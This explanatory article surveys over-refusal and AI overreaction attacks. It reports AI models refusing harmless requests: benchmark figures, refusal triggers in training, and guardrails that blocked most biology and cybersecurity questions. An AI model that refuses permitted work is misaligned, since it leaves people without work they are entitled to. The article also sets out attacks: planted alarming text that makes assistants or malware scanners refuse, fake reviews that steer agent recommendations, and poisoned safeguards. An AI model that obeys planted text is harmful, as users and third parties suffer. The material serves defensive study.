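# Attacks that make AI safety mechanisms overreact

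## What does it mean to attack a safety mechanism by making it overreact?

Computer systems have many mechanisms to prevent harm. For example, a chatbot declines dangerous requests, and a bank freezes a card that looks stolen. Most attacks on these mechanisms aim to get past them, but an attacker can also trigger one so that its response does the damage. An induced overreaction occurs when an attacker deliberately causes a safety mechanism to respond harmfully to something that did not warrant the response.

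Suppose an office has an assistant built on a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to write text of its own. Each morning it summarises the files in a shared folder. Someone with access to the folder adds a paragraph to one file that reads like a request for help with a weapon. When the assistant reads that file, it politely refuses to write the summary. Nobody in the office asked for anything harmful, and nobody stole data or broke into a machine. But the staff can't use the assistant until someone finds the paragraph, and the refusal may not show which file contains it.

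### Detector and response

Every safety mechanism can be split into two parts, a detector and a response. The detector sorts items (requests, files, log-ins) into harmful and harmless, and the response follows when it marks an item as harmful. Detectors make two kinds of error. They can mark a harmless item as harmful (a false positive) or let a harmful item through (a false negative). The University of Texas at Austin's *Intrusion Detection* lecture points out that avoiding only one kind is easy, since a detector can avoid all false negatives by flagging everything, or all false positives by flagging nothing.

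To cause an overreaction, an attacker needs a detector that makes mistakes and a response that does harm. If a filter wrongly flags a message but only adds a line to a log that nobody reads, the attacker gains nothing. A drastic response is also useless to the attacker if the detector never fires by mistake.

The simplest example does not involve AI. *CAPEC-2*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack patterns maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, describes an old trick on the auction site eBay. The site displayed the highest bidder's user name and temporarily locked an account after three wrong passwords. In the last minutes of an auction, a rival could enter the leader's name with three wrong passwords, then place a higher bid while the leader was locked out. The site counted the failed logins correctly, but they were not a sign of a break-in attempt, because anyone could enter wrong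 passwords under someone else's name. The entry advises designers of security features to "consider how they can be misused and made to turn on themselves". MITRE also lists a lockout that triggers too easily as a separate software weakness.

With language models, the detector usually sits in one of two places. A trained refusal is a model's own learned habit of declining requests it judges harmful. A guardrail is a separate filter that reads a model's input or output and can block it. Some guardrails match forbidden words, while others are language models themselves, such as Meta's Llama Guard, which labels conversations as safe or unsafe. Because a guardrail works separately, it can block an answer that the model underneath would have got right. The response may be a refusal or a blocked message. It may also be quarantine, the isolation of an account, file, program or agent while it is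 under suspicion. (An agent is a model that acts on a user's behalf, for instance by browsing and booking.)

An attacker still has to get something alarming to the detector, usually through prompt injection, which means placing text in material a model reads in order to change what the model does. In *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models*, Xu and Parhi (2025) trace the problem to the way language models work, since a model has trouble telling a developer's instructions from a user's input. The familiar kind of injection contains a command, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. An attacker who only wants a refusal often doesn't need a command, because alarming content may be enough.

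### Four aims

The most direct aim is denial of service, an attack that stops legitimate users from using a system. *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025) defines this goal formally, treating the safeguard as a function that returns 1 for a request it finds unsafe and 0 otherwise. Each request combines the user's message with a template, the fixed text that the user's software wraps around every message. The attacker alters the template, perhaps through a software flaw or by persuading people to download a doctored one. The attack succeeds completely if the safeguard now returns 1 for every safe request for which it used to return 0. The paper also considers an attacker who leaves the template alone and corrupts the safeguard's training data, which changes the function itself.

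Other attackers want to stop an inspection before it reaches a verdict. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026), written for JFrog, a company that sells scanners, reports that malware authors have put text about weapons at the top of a malicious file so that an AI scanner refuses to continue. Attackers usually try to make a scanner label a file "clean", but this attack succeeds if the scanner gives no verdict.

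An overreaction can also harm a third party. In *Voluntary Servitude*, Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested this on models that choose a service for a traveller. They wrote fake customer reviews that accused legitimate firms of a hazard, such as a lapsed certification, and recommended a made-up competitor. They mixed these into pages of genuine reviews for ten kinds of travel service, so that a quarter of the reviews on each page were fake. The model recommended the made-up firm in 60.4% of queries, compared with 0.7% when the page had no fake reviews. The 60.4% figure is the attack success rate, which is the share of test cases in which an attack achieves its aim, as each study defines it.

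The controls in this experiment make its explanation fairly convincing. When Zendel and colleagues replaced the hazard with an accusation of ethical misconduct, the success rate fell to 8.2%, about the same as for reviews that only praised the made-up firm (6.8%). Most successful attacks also worked by making the model remove legitimate firms from the list rather than rank them lower. On four of the six models, this happened in at least 97% of successes. The fake reviews contained no instructions to the model, so filters that look for injected commands mostly let them through. One commercial filter passed 78% of them but only 16% of comparable texts with commands. The headline figure assumes that the fake reviews have already reached the model. With a search step in between, success ranged from 1% to 57%, depending largely on how the search worked.

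Finally, an attacker may want to discredit the alarm, so that people ignore it or switch it off. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists eroding confidence in those systems as one of attackers' goals. In one technique from the catalogue, *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data*, the attacker sends junk that raises the number of detections and wastes the time of the analysts who review them. In a variant, the attacker floods AI agents with trivial events that each need human approval. According to MITRE's *Erode AI Model Integrity*, this can end with the organisation spending money on repairs and doing by hand the work it had wanted to automate.

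Such attacks exploit alert fatigue, the decline in attention and response that follows many false or unimportant alarms. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) cites a 1948 source for the advice that an intruder should tackle an electronic alarm during a site's normal working hours, when the guards are more used to false alarms.

### How a false alarm becomes a missed threat

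An attacker may be able to smuggle malware past a scanner by making it refuse to analyze the file. Whether a refusal is the cautious outcome depends on what the rest of the system does next. The refusal produces a null result, meaning the check ends without a verdict, and whoever builds the system has to decide how to handle it. A fail-open system treats a null result as permission to proceed, while a fail-closed system treats it as a reason to block.

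Suppose a company uses a model to check each new software package and installs any package the model doesn't flag. An attacker hides malware in a package and puts a paragraph about weapons above it. The model mistakes the paragraph for a dangerous request and refuses to analyze the package. The refusal is a false positive, since nobody was asking for a weapon. But because the model hasn't flagged the package, the installer installs the malware, which is a false negative for the company's screening process as a whole.

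Failing closed prevents this miss, but it lets anyone who can put the same paragraph into a harmless package stop the company from installing software it needs. Cohen recommends a third option, sending the file to another kind of check or to a person. That advice comes from a vendor, but it agrees with the technical analysis quoted in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026). According to that analysis, conventional detection rules still work on such files, and the trick mainly threatens naive systems that put a language model first.

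### Integrity and availability

Computer security research had a category that covered these attacks well before chatbots existed. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) classified attacks on systems that learn from data, using as its running example an intrusion detection system, software that watches a network for signs of a break-in. It separated attacks by the kind of harm they cause. An integrity attack makes the system classify intrusions as normal, which is a false negative. An availability attack causes so many false negatives and false positives that the system becomes effectively unusable.

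They also classified attacks by how the attacker exerts influence and by target. A causative attack tampers with the training data, while an exploratory attack only probes the finished system. The target can range from one person or service to everything the system handles.

Attacks that induce overreaction are mostly availability attacks. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues imagined an attacker who corrupts a system's training until it rejects many legitimate web connections. They noted that the purpose may be to force the administrator to disable the system, which is the discrediting aim. The corruption of a safeguard described by Zhang and colleagues is also a causative availability attack.

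The scheme fits text planted in a file less well. Such text changes no training data, so it counts as exploratory, but Barreno and colleagues describe exploratory attacks mainly as ways of discovering information. They do mention an attacker who manipulates normal items so that the system misclassifies them, which is close to what the paragraph in the office folder does. The scheme is also hard to apply because it describes a single learning system. With the software package, the scanner suffers an availability failure because it stops doing its job, and the company suffers an integrity failure because malware passes as harmless. Anyone classifying such an attack has to state whether they mean the failure of the scanner or that of the company.

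### Over-refusal and exhaustion

Models also refuse harmless requests when nobody is attacking them. The term over-refusal covers both these accidental refusals and the ones an attacker provokes. Superficial cues such as safety-related keywords often cause over-refusal, according to *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026). An attacker exploits the same weakness by finding one input that reliably triggers the detector and attaching it to every request. The rate of accidental over-refusal is an average over ordinary requests, so a low rate is weak evidence that a model is hard to provoke. A model that wrongly refuses one ordinary request in a thousand may still refuse nearly all of them once someone has found the right addition.

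Attacks that only exhaust computing power also deny service, but they don't require a safety mechanism to misjudge anything. In the simplest form, which MITRE calls *Excessive Queries*, an attacker sends more ordinary queries than the system can handle. Other attackers make a model write at enormous length, for example by asking it to count to a very large number. Xu and Parhi list such attacks beside the one by Zhang and colleagues because they all deny users a service. An exhaustion attack leaves the server too busy to answer, whereas a safety mechanism that overreacts may block requests the server has the capacity to handle.

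*From Shield to Target* (2026) describes a borderline case, in which planted text draws a guardrail into very long reasoning. In standalone tests, the guardrails used 13 to 63 times more tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. The guardrail runs out of time rather than raising a false alarm. But if the system around it fails open, meaning it proceeds when the check doesn't finish, the attacker can use the delay to get past the check.

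### Why most alarms are false to begin with

An attacker who wants to discredit an alarm starts with an advantage. Alarms about rare events are mostly false even when nobody interferes, and the reason is arithmetic. The base rate, p, is the share of all items checked that are in fact harmful. Let s be the detection rate, the share of harmful items that the detector catches, and let f be the false-positive rate, the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. Bayes' theorem then gives:

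share of alarms that are real = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

The top of the fraction counts correct alarms, and the bottom counts all alarms. Axelsson applied this argument to intrusion detection.

A hypothetical detector checks 1,000,000 items a day, of which 10 are harmful (p = 0.00001). It catches 90% of harmful items (s = 0.9) and wrongly flags one harmless item in a thousand (f = 0.001). Each day it raises 9 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so about 0.9% of its alarms are real.

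Catching more of the harmful items barely helps, since even a perfect detection rate raises the share of alarms that are real to only about 1%. Cutting the false-positive rate helps far more. At one in 10,000, the share is about 8%, and at one in 100,000 it is about 47%. Axelsson reached the same conclusion with slightly different numbers, for a small computer installation with 1,000,000 log entries a day and two intrusions that each touch ten entries. With a perfect detection rate and a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, about two thirds of alarms would be real. At one in 1,000, the share drops to about 2%, and Axelsson expected that staff would have stopped caring about the alarm. This was a judgement based on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, as no one had yet run experiments on how many false alarms security staff tolerate.

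The same arithmetic applies to automatic responses. If every alarm in the worked example locks an account, the mechanism locks about 1,000 innocent accounts a day to stop 9 harmful ones, even without an attack. An attacker can worsen this ratio without hiding any harmful items. Adding 1,000 harmless items that reliably trigger the detector lowers the share of real alarms to 9 in 2,009, or less than 0.5%. An attacker targeting one person needs to cause only one more false alarm, which arrives among about 1,000 others that no attacker caused.

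## Where did the idea come from, and how far does the comparison with autoimmunity hold?

Burglars worked out long ago that they could make guards stop responding to an alarm by setting it off themselves. *Locks and Alarms*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, describes how a thief might do this at an art gallery. On a stormy night the thief triggers the alarm, leaves no sign of a break-in and hides in the bushes. The guards come out, find nothing and go back inside. Half an hour later the thief triggers the alarm again, and this time nobody comes. The storm helps because bad weather sets off most sensors, which gives the guards an innocent explanation.

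The trick can work even on people who never get tired of alarms. Many police forces stop sending a car to a site, typically after three to five false alarms in a year, until a keyholder or the alarm company has checked it. Someone who knows the rule can set off that many false alarms before a break-in. Thieves have also tried to set off alarms in several buildings at once so that the local police can't respond to them all.

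A burglar who repeatedly sets off an alarm wants people to stop responding to it. The bidder who locked a rival out of eBay wanted the security system to respond, because the lockout itself did the damage. Attackers on computer networks have since used both methods.

### Forged attacks on intrusion detectors

Snort is a free intrusion detection program that compares network traffic with signatures, which are patterns taken from known attacks. In 2001 it checked most packets, the small units in which traffic travels, one at a time. Patton, Yurcik and Doss (2001) showed in *An Achilles' Heel in Signature-Based IDS* that anyone who knew the signatures could write packets to match them. Their tool imitated nearly every attack in Snort's rule files, setting off several hundred different alarms. They called the technique "squealing", after the pig in Snort's logo.

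A squealing packet can raise an alarm without attacking anything. One of Snort's rules, for example, matched the reply that a hidden remote-control program sends when an intruder connects to it. A single forged packet resembling that reply raised the alarm, even though no such program was running. The attacker could also forge the sender's address to cast suspicion on an innocent machine.

Patton and colleagues listed several uses for false alarms. An attacker could use them to hide a real attack, frame a third party, make a detector's records worthless as evidence, or corrupt the statistics from which some detectors learn what normal traffic looks like. The use closest to the burglar's is conditioning, in which the attacker repeats a harmless pattern until the administrator marks it as a false positive, then uses the same pattern for a real attack. The experiment established only that the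 forged packets set off the alarms. Patton and colleagues argued for their predictions about how administrators would respond, but did not test them.

Others were building similar tools at the time. One tool, Stick, could send 450 forged attacks from random addresses within two seconds, enough to disable a detector by flooding it. Patton and colleagues worried more about quiet forgery, because a competent administrator would recognise such a flood. They suggested that detectors track whole connections, so that a stray packet from a connection that was never opened would no longer trigger an alarm.

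### The allergy attack

People wrote Snort's signatures by hand, but by the mid-2000s researchers were building systems that generated them automatically, because worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) were spreading faster than people could respond. In *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, Chung and Mok (2006) showed that an attacker could choose what such a system would block. They defined an allergy attack as a denial of service in which the attacker induces the system to generate signatures that match normal traffic.

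They tried it on a system called Autograph, which works in four steps:

1. Autograph watches for outside addresses that make many failed attempts to connect to the network. Worms look for victims by trying addresses at random, so it labels these addresses as scanners.
2. Whatever a scanner then sends over a successful connection goes into a pool of suspicious traffic.
3. When the pool is large enough, Autograph cuts its contents into blocks and looks for the blocks that recur most often. A worm sends copies of itself, so parts of its code should recur.
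4. The commonest blocks become signatures, and the network's outer defences drop any later traffic that contains them, whoever sent it.

Each step makes sense against a worm, but none checks whether the recurring block is harmful. An attacker therefore needs only a few machines. They first make enough failed connections for Autograph to label them as scanners, then connect normally and repeatedly request an ordinary web page. The recurring block is now part of a legitimate request. Autograph makes a signature from it, and from then on the network rejects every request for that page.

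To prevent such accidents, Autograph's operators check new signatures by hand during a training period and blacklist any that match normal traffic, which stops Autograph from using them again. Chung and Mok tested the hardest case by blacklisting every block from the requests they planned to attack and from five related requests. They got around the blacklist by sending fragments of requests. Autograph divides a request into blocks based on its content, so a complete request always yields the same blocks. But a fragment that starts partway through a request can yield a new block that straddles two blacklisted ones and is contained in neither. The attacker doesn't need to know where the blocks begin and end, because some randomly chosen fragments will work.

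Chung and Mok used two machines to attack requests for three pages on their own department's website. In each round, the machines sent 30 random fragments of a request, each over 50 connections. In every setting they tried with fragments long enough to form a block, at least 8 of 10 rounds produced a signature. A single signature is enough to block the page, and many blocked far more, including every request from Internet Explorer.

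They ran these tests offline, feeding Autograph recordings of their own traffic, so no real scanners were competing for space in the suspicious pool. They argued that 20 machines sending more copies would swamp any competition, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. A successful attack would outlast an ordinary flood of traffic, because the page stays blocked until someone finds and removes the signature.

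An obvious remedy is to compare each new signature with a large sample of normal traffic and discard any that match. Chung and Mok pointed out that an attacker can get past this check by targeting traffic that doesn't exist yet. For example, news sites often put the date in their web addresses. A signature containing next week's date matches nothing in today's sample, so it passes the check and starts blocking readers next week. In a 2007 follow-up, *Advanced Allergy Attacks*, they described two more attacks that the check can't stop if normal traffic has certain characteristics, which are common in practice.

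The 2006 paper also analysed eight other signature generators without testing them. It attributed the weakness to ignoring how a piece of traffic contributes to an attack. One system, Vigilante, seemed safe because it took this into account. When Vigilante detects an attack, it replays the attack in an isolated environment, works out which features of the input led to the takeover, and blocks only inputs with those features.

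An accurate detector did not solve the problem on its own. FLIPS, a system that generated attack signatures, acted only after a detector on the server had confirmed a real attempt to inject code. It then searched its recent suspicious requests for the one that most resembled the injected material. According to Chung and Mok, an attacker could send a slightly odd copy of a legitimate request, then a real attack with that copy inside it. The detector would correctly report the attack, but FLIPS would build its signature from the copy instead of the attack.

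### Poisoned spam filters

Spam filters that learn from their users' mail have the same weakness. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a 2004 experiment by Stern, Mason and Shepherd, who added common English words to the spam used to train a filter. The share of messages marked as spam that were actually spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

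Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, took the idea much further with SpamBayes, a popular filter of the time. SpamBayes gives every word a score between 0 (typical of legitimate mail) and 1 (typical of spam). Let a be the share of spam messages in the training mail that contain the word, and b the share of legitimate messages that do. Apart from a small correction for rare words,

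score = a / (a + b)

The filter then combines the scores of a message's most telling words and labels the message as legitimate, spam or unsure.

Suppose the training mail consists of 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spam messages, and the word "invoice" appears in 20 of the legitimate ones and 5 of the spam. Then a is 0.1%, b is 0.4%, and the score is 0.2, which counts in a message's favour. An attacker then sends 101 messages, each containing a huge list of words that includes "invoice". The user or the filter's operator correctly labels them as spam, so the word now appears in 106 of 5,101 spam messages. This raises a to about 2.1% and the score to 0.84. The same 101 messages also raise the scores of thousands of other ordinary words.

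In the experiments, the attack messages contained the 90,000 most common words from a collection of online discussions. When these messages made up 1% of the training mail, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The messages were very long, so they made up far more than 1% of the text. At 2% of the training mail, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other messages combined. An operator who checked message length might well have noticed them. Nelson and colleagues expected most users to give up on a filter that performed this badly, which would help a spammer.

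An attacker can also target a single message. A company bidding for a contract, for example, could try to keep a competitor's bid from reaching the customer by sending the customer spam that contains the competitor's name, products and staff. One test used 20 target messages and added 300 attack messages to an inbox of 5,000. An attacker who guessed 30% of the words in a target changed how the filter classified it 60% of the time.

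Nelson and colleagues tested a defence that measures how much worse the filter gets when it trains on a given message. It caught every word-list message and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against the targeted attack because the harm falls on a message that hasn't arrived yet, so the mail already in hand shows little sign of it. Testing on a sample of normal traffic has the same weakness, since the sample can't include next week's news.

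### Censors turned on bystanders

Attackers can also redirect defences that don't learn. Several governments filter the internet traffic that crosses their borders, and some of their equipment keeps blocking traffic between two machines for a minute or more after detecting forbidden content, even if nothing they send afterwards is forbidden. In *Your Censor is My Censor*, Bock, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) used this to attack machines they controlled. The attacker sends forbidden content to a server across the border, forging the victim's address as the sender's, and the censor then cuts the victim off from that server.

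Attackers could forge an address because none of the censors the team tested required the full exchange of three short messages that normally opens a connection between two machines. Two packets were usually enough. Requiring the full exchange would have been a serious obstacle, since an attacker posing as someone else never sees the server's replies.

The attacking machine was in the United States. The attack worked every time against servers in Iran, for victims in every location tested. In Kazakhstan it worked every time with one type of web traffic, but only for some victims with another. In China the success rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the victim, server and type of traffic. The researchers suspected that the attack fails when the attacker's packets and the victim's pass through different censorship equipment, and records of the routes mostly fitted this explanation.

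The attack required little traffic. Iran's equipment blocks one combination of port numbers at a time (a port number identifies a particular connection on a machine), so the attacker has to cover all 65,535 ports that the victim might use. With two packets for each port and a block that lasts 180 seconds, this takes 2 × 65,535 / 180, or about 728 packets a second, which an ordinary home connection can manage. In Iran and Kazakhstan, the victim's own attempts to reconnect also restarted the block's timer.

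Bock and colleagues knew of one earlier case, from 2014. China's national firewall was collecting addresses from a public list of servers run by VPN Gate, a service for getting around censorship, and blocking them without checking what they were. VPN Gate's developers began adding innocent addresses to the list. For two days they could choose which addresses the firewall blocked, until it started to verify them.

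In a companion study, Bock, Alaraj and colleagues found that attackers could also make ordinary firewalls in countries without national censorship flood a victim with traffic.

### How the body avoids attacking itself

People often compare defences that harm what they protect to autoimmune disease, in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissue. How well the comparison fits depends on how the immune system picks its targets.

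T cells, white blood cells that recognise fragments of protein displayed on the surface of other cells, do much of the work. The body assembles each T cell's receptor partly at random, so together the cells can recognise microbes that the body has never encountered. Some receptors inevitably fit the body's own proteins. The thymus, an organ in the chest where T cells mature, removes most of the cells that react strongly to these proteins, and other mechanisms restrain many of those that remain. This produces self-tolerance. When self-tolerance fails, the immune system can, for example, destroy the cells that make insulin, which causes type 1 diabetes.

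In both an autoimmune disease and an induced overreaction, a detector makes a mistake and the response does the damage. But ordinary autoimmunity has no attacker. It arises from some mixture of inheritance, environment and chance, and nothing benefits from it. Its nearest counterpart in a language model is over-refusal that nobody provoked. An allergy has no attacker either, but Chung and Mok's choice of that name fits their attack a little better, because an allergy is a reaction to something harmless from outside the body, such as pollen, and the blocked web requests also came from outside.

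Molecular mimicry is a closer match. Some microbes carry molecules that resemble the body's own, so an immune response to the microbe can spread to healthy tissue. This is the leading explanation for rheumatic fever, in which a streptococcal throat infection leads to heart inflammation. Similarly, Autograph rightly treated machines that were scanning the network as suspicious, but the signature it derived from their traffic also matched traffic from other machines. The targeted attack on SpamBayes works this way too, because the attacker puts a competitor's vocabulary into real spam.

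Superantigens are toxins that can activate as many as one in five T cells at once, whereas an ordinary protein fragment activates far fewer than one in a thousand because few receptors fit it. A superantigen links a T cell to a cell displaying a fragment by binding to both outside the site where the receptor normally recognises the fragment, so it hardly matters what the fragment is. The activated T cells release large amounts of signalling molecules, which can cause fever, a collapse in blood pressure and organ failure. Some strains of staphylococcus cause toxic shock syndrome this way.

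The word-list attack on SpamBayes is somewhat like this, since a single kind of message raised the scores of tens of thousands of unrelated words. Stick is a weaker parallel because it set off many alarms by matching each signature separately. A true counterpart would exploit how a detector works to set it off regardless of the rest of the input. If the comparison holds, defenders should expect such triggers to exist.

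### The second signal

A T cell that has never responded before usually needs two signals to activate. The first comes from recognising a fragment. The second comes from the cell displaying the fragment, through separate molecules that it produces in quantity mainly when it has detected signs of infection or damage. A T cell that gets the first signal without the second tends to become unresponsive. This is one reason a chance match with a harmless protein seldom leads to disease.

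Several of the systems above lacked an equivalent, and adding one helped. China's firewall stopped blocking VPN Gate's innocent addresses once it began checking them. Patton and colleagues wanted Snort to check for a real connection as well as a matching packet. Vigilante blocks an input only for features that it has detected leading to a takeover.

FLIPS shows the limit of requiring a second signal. It acted only when two detectors had both fired, but an attacker could trigger one with an odd-looking request and the other with a genuine attack. Superantigens get around the body's two-signal requirement in a comparable way. They act through the cells that supply the second signal, and some also bind to the T cell's receptor for it. So a second check should help to the extent that it is hard to fake and its evidence concerns the same item the system is about to block.

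### Immune systems for computers

Computer scientists borrowed from immunology well before anyone described an allergy attack. Forrest, Perelson and colleagues (1994), in *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer*, treated computer protection as the problem of learning to tell self from other. In their method, which copies the thymus, a program generates detectors at random, throws away any that match the data it is supposed to protect, and keeps the rest. If one of those later matches the data, the data must have changed.

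*Principles of a Computer Immune System* (Somayaji, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 1997) lists features of the immune system that computers could usefully copy, including automated response and imperfect detection. Both are sensible, since people are slow and no detector is perfect, but together they are what an attacker needs to induce an overreaction.

The idea has returned with AI. In *To defend against malicious AI*, Nouri (2025) proposes a "digital immune system" of models that learn what normal activity looks like in power grids, laboratories and other important systems, and act on deviations "before humans even know something is wrong". Nouri asks for these models to be hardened against tampering. But the burglars, spammers and forgers described above fed misleading input through the channels each defence was built to monitor, and did not have to tamper with the defence. A system that acts before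 anyone notices would give them more opportunities to do this.

Supporters of immune systems for AI agents suggest that large numbers of agents could watch one another and isolate any agent that enough of the others flag. They acknowledge that biological immune systems can malfunction, as in autoimmune disease. Requiring several monitors to agree is a kind of second signal and would protect against one faulty or corrupted monitor. It would do much less against an attacker who provokes an alarm if the monitors were copies of the same model, because text that triggers one would probably trigger them all.

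### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike microbes, attackers can plan. A bacterium produces a superantigen because doing so helped its ancestors survive, and it can't choose a particular person to harm or save the toxin for a convenient day. In Chung and Mok's attack, the attacker chooses which web page becomes unavailable. Someone attacking a spam filter can wait until the week bids are due and rehearse on a copy of the same software. Rehearsal works because copies of software behave alike. People's immune systems differ, so an infection that causes rheumatic fever in one person leaves most others unharmed. Somayaji and colleagues had included this diversity in their list of immune system features worth copying.

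Self is also harder to define in a computer system. The body changes as it grows, but most of its proteins stay the same for life, so the thymus can test T cells against a fairly complete sample of them. A company's normal traffic changes whenever it publishes a page, hires someone or updates a program. Autograph's blacklist and the sample of normal traffic serve the same purpose as the thymus, but neither can include content that doesn't exist yet, which is why the attack on next week's news succeeds. Retraining more often reduces this problem, but it also gives an attacker more chances to influence what the system learns.

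The hardest difference to reconcile is whose interests the defence serves. An immune system serves one body, so when it destroys healthy tissue it harms the body it is meant to protect, which is a malfunction by any standard. A national firewall serves a government, and many of the people whose traffic it inspects would call it harmful even when it works correctly. When an attacker uses it to cut off a traveller in Dublin, the government may lose nothing and have little reason to fix the fault. A company may likewise have little reason to fix a filter that blocks strangers' messages, because the people who could repair it aren't the ones who miss the mail.

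## Why do AI models refuse harmless requests?

When no attack is involved, models refuse harmless requests mainly because of how developers train them to refuse. A model that has only learned to predict text will continue almost anything, including instructions for a crime, so developers train it further on harmful requests paired with refusals. These examples don't mark which words made a request harmful, so the model has to infer that and can come to associate refusal with the wrong words.

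### Refusal triggers

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "refusal triggers" for the harmless parts of requests that models are trained to refuse. One example is a request for help with a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as real customers. The harm lies in the deception, but training a model to refuse this request also links refusal to making a video, endorsing a product and asking for help.

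To test this account, researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each harmful training request and keep everything else. For example, a request about breaking into a locked filing cabinet to steal documents became one about legally retrieving documents from a filing cabinet. They then gave the cleaned requests to a small version of Llama 3 that had been modified to remove its refusals. Before safety training, the model refused 3.6% of them. After training only on harmful requests and refusals, it refused all of them. When the training also included ordinary requests with helpful answers, it still refused 71%.

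The researchers then rewrote the cleaned requests in three steps, each less like the original. The loosest version of the filing cabinet request asked only how to obtain documents safely from an office. After the mixed training, the model refused less often as the requests became less like the originals, but it still refused 45% of the loosest versions.

Xue and colleagues also compared activations, the long lists of numbers that a language model turns text into and recalculates layer by layer. In a version of Llama 2 trained to refuse, the harmless questions that the model rejected had activations closer to those of the refusal triggers than the questions it answered did. This is only a correlation, but their remedy provides stronger evidence. They trained the Llama 3 model on harmful requests alongside either about 22,000 general harmless instructions or 248 harmless requests built from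 the triggers. The model trained with the general set refused 96% of grade-school maths problems and 57% of ordinary dialogue questions, compared with 1% and 21% for the model trained with the 248 matched requests.

These tests used small open models and identified refusals by keyword search. No commercial assistant refuses nearly all maths problems, so the figures are better evidence of how the mistake can arise than of how common it is.

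Whether a model refuses a request can depend on the kind of answer requested as well as the subject. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) took 265 requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, that commercial models refused on only some attempts. When Jordan rewrote them to ask for an explanation of the same topic, the models answered 263 of them every time.

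### The refusal direction

In 2024 Arditi and colleagues identified a pattern of activations that accompanies refusal. The calculation is simple:

refusal direction = average activations on harmful requests − average activations on harmless requests

Removing this pattern from a model's activations makes the model answer harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. Someone who can only send text can't edit activations directly, but text that pushes them toward this pattern should also cause refusals, whatever else the request contains. Such text would be analogous to a superantigen in the immune system.

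Later work suggests, however, that recognising harm and deciding to refuse are partly separate, a finding that Jordan credits to a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) trained a simple classifier to detect harm from a small model's activations. The classifier rated only 12% of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions as harmful. In a further test that varied real harm and alarming vocabulary independently, refusal depended mostly on the harm and less on the vocabulary.

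A single direction in a model's activations may not capture the whole decision to refuse. Kwon found no single direction in Qwen models that predicted refusals well or controlled them, although a classifier using all the activations predicted them better. SmolLM2, a model from another family, did seem to rely on one direction. Most of Kwon's experiments used models far smaller than commercial assistants.

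Training also affects how concentrated refusal is within a model. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) gradually switched off the neurons most responsible for refusal in four models while training the rest to take over. Removing the refusal direction then had much less effect. They wanted to stop attackers from disabling refusals, which won't necessarily make refusals harder to provoke.

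### Over-refusal tests

Röttger and colleagues released XSTest, the first test devoted to over-refusal, in 2023. Its 250 handwritten safe prompts span ten categories and include a question about how to kill a Python process. "Kill" is the usual word for stopping a running program, but some models treated questions like this as requests for help with violence.

OR-Bench followed in 2024 and automated the work. It used a language model to rewrite harmful requests into harmless ones that still looked alarming, then used other models to filter out any that remained harmful. This produced 80,000 prompts, including a hard set of about 1,300 that even strong models often refused.

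Jordan ran both tests and FalseReject, a newer collection of harmless prompts, on six commercial models in August 2026. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each model refused. A reply counted as a refusal only if two other models both classified it as one.

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench, hard set | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 |
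| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 |

Current models have nearly solved XSTest, but they still refuse some harmless prompts in the harder collections. The table leaves out prompts that a guardrail stopped before the model finished answering. This mattered mainly for Opus 5, whose guardrail blocked another 17.4% of the hard OR-Bench prompts and 13.0% of FalseReject. Its guardrail therefore caused about three quarters of the refusals a user would see on the OR-Bench set.

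Guardrails also explain much of the disagreement over Anthropic's other recent models. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5 had very low over-refusal on topics covered by the company's usage policy. But *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* cites an outside tester, Vals AI, that saw the model refuse nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found that the model missed 258 questions on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Three other models all answered 215 of these correctly, which suggests that refusals rather than difficulty explain most of the misses.

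Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In its *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic acknowledges that the model's cybersecurity filters still block some harmless uses. The company accepted this in exchange for a wider safety margin on a more capable model.

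Those filters can still make a model unusable for some harmless work. *GlobeBench* (2026) tests how well models simulate environments in text, and four Claude models refused a large share of its items. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 each refused about 41%, and the older Fable 5 refused 80%. Nearly all of these refusals cited restrictions on cybersecurity content. Providers refused no requests to the other 16 models.

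### Refusals caused by the surrounding text

Sensitive passages in the context can also make a model refuse a harmless question about them, as *COVER* (2025) showed. For example, a historian who asks for a summary of wartime letters may get a refusal because of what the letters describe. An attacker can exploit this weakness by planting a document that makes an assistant refuse to answer.

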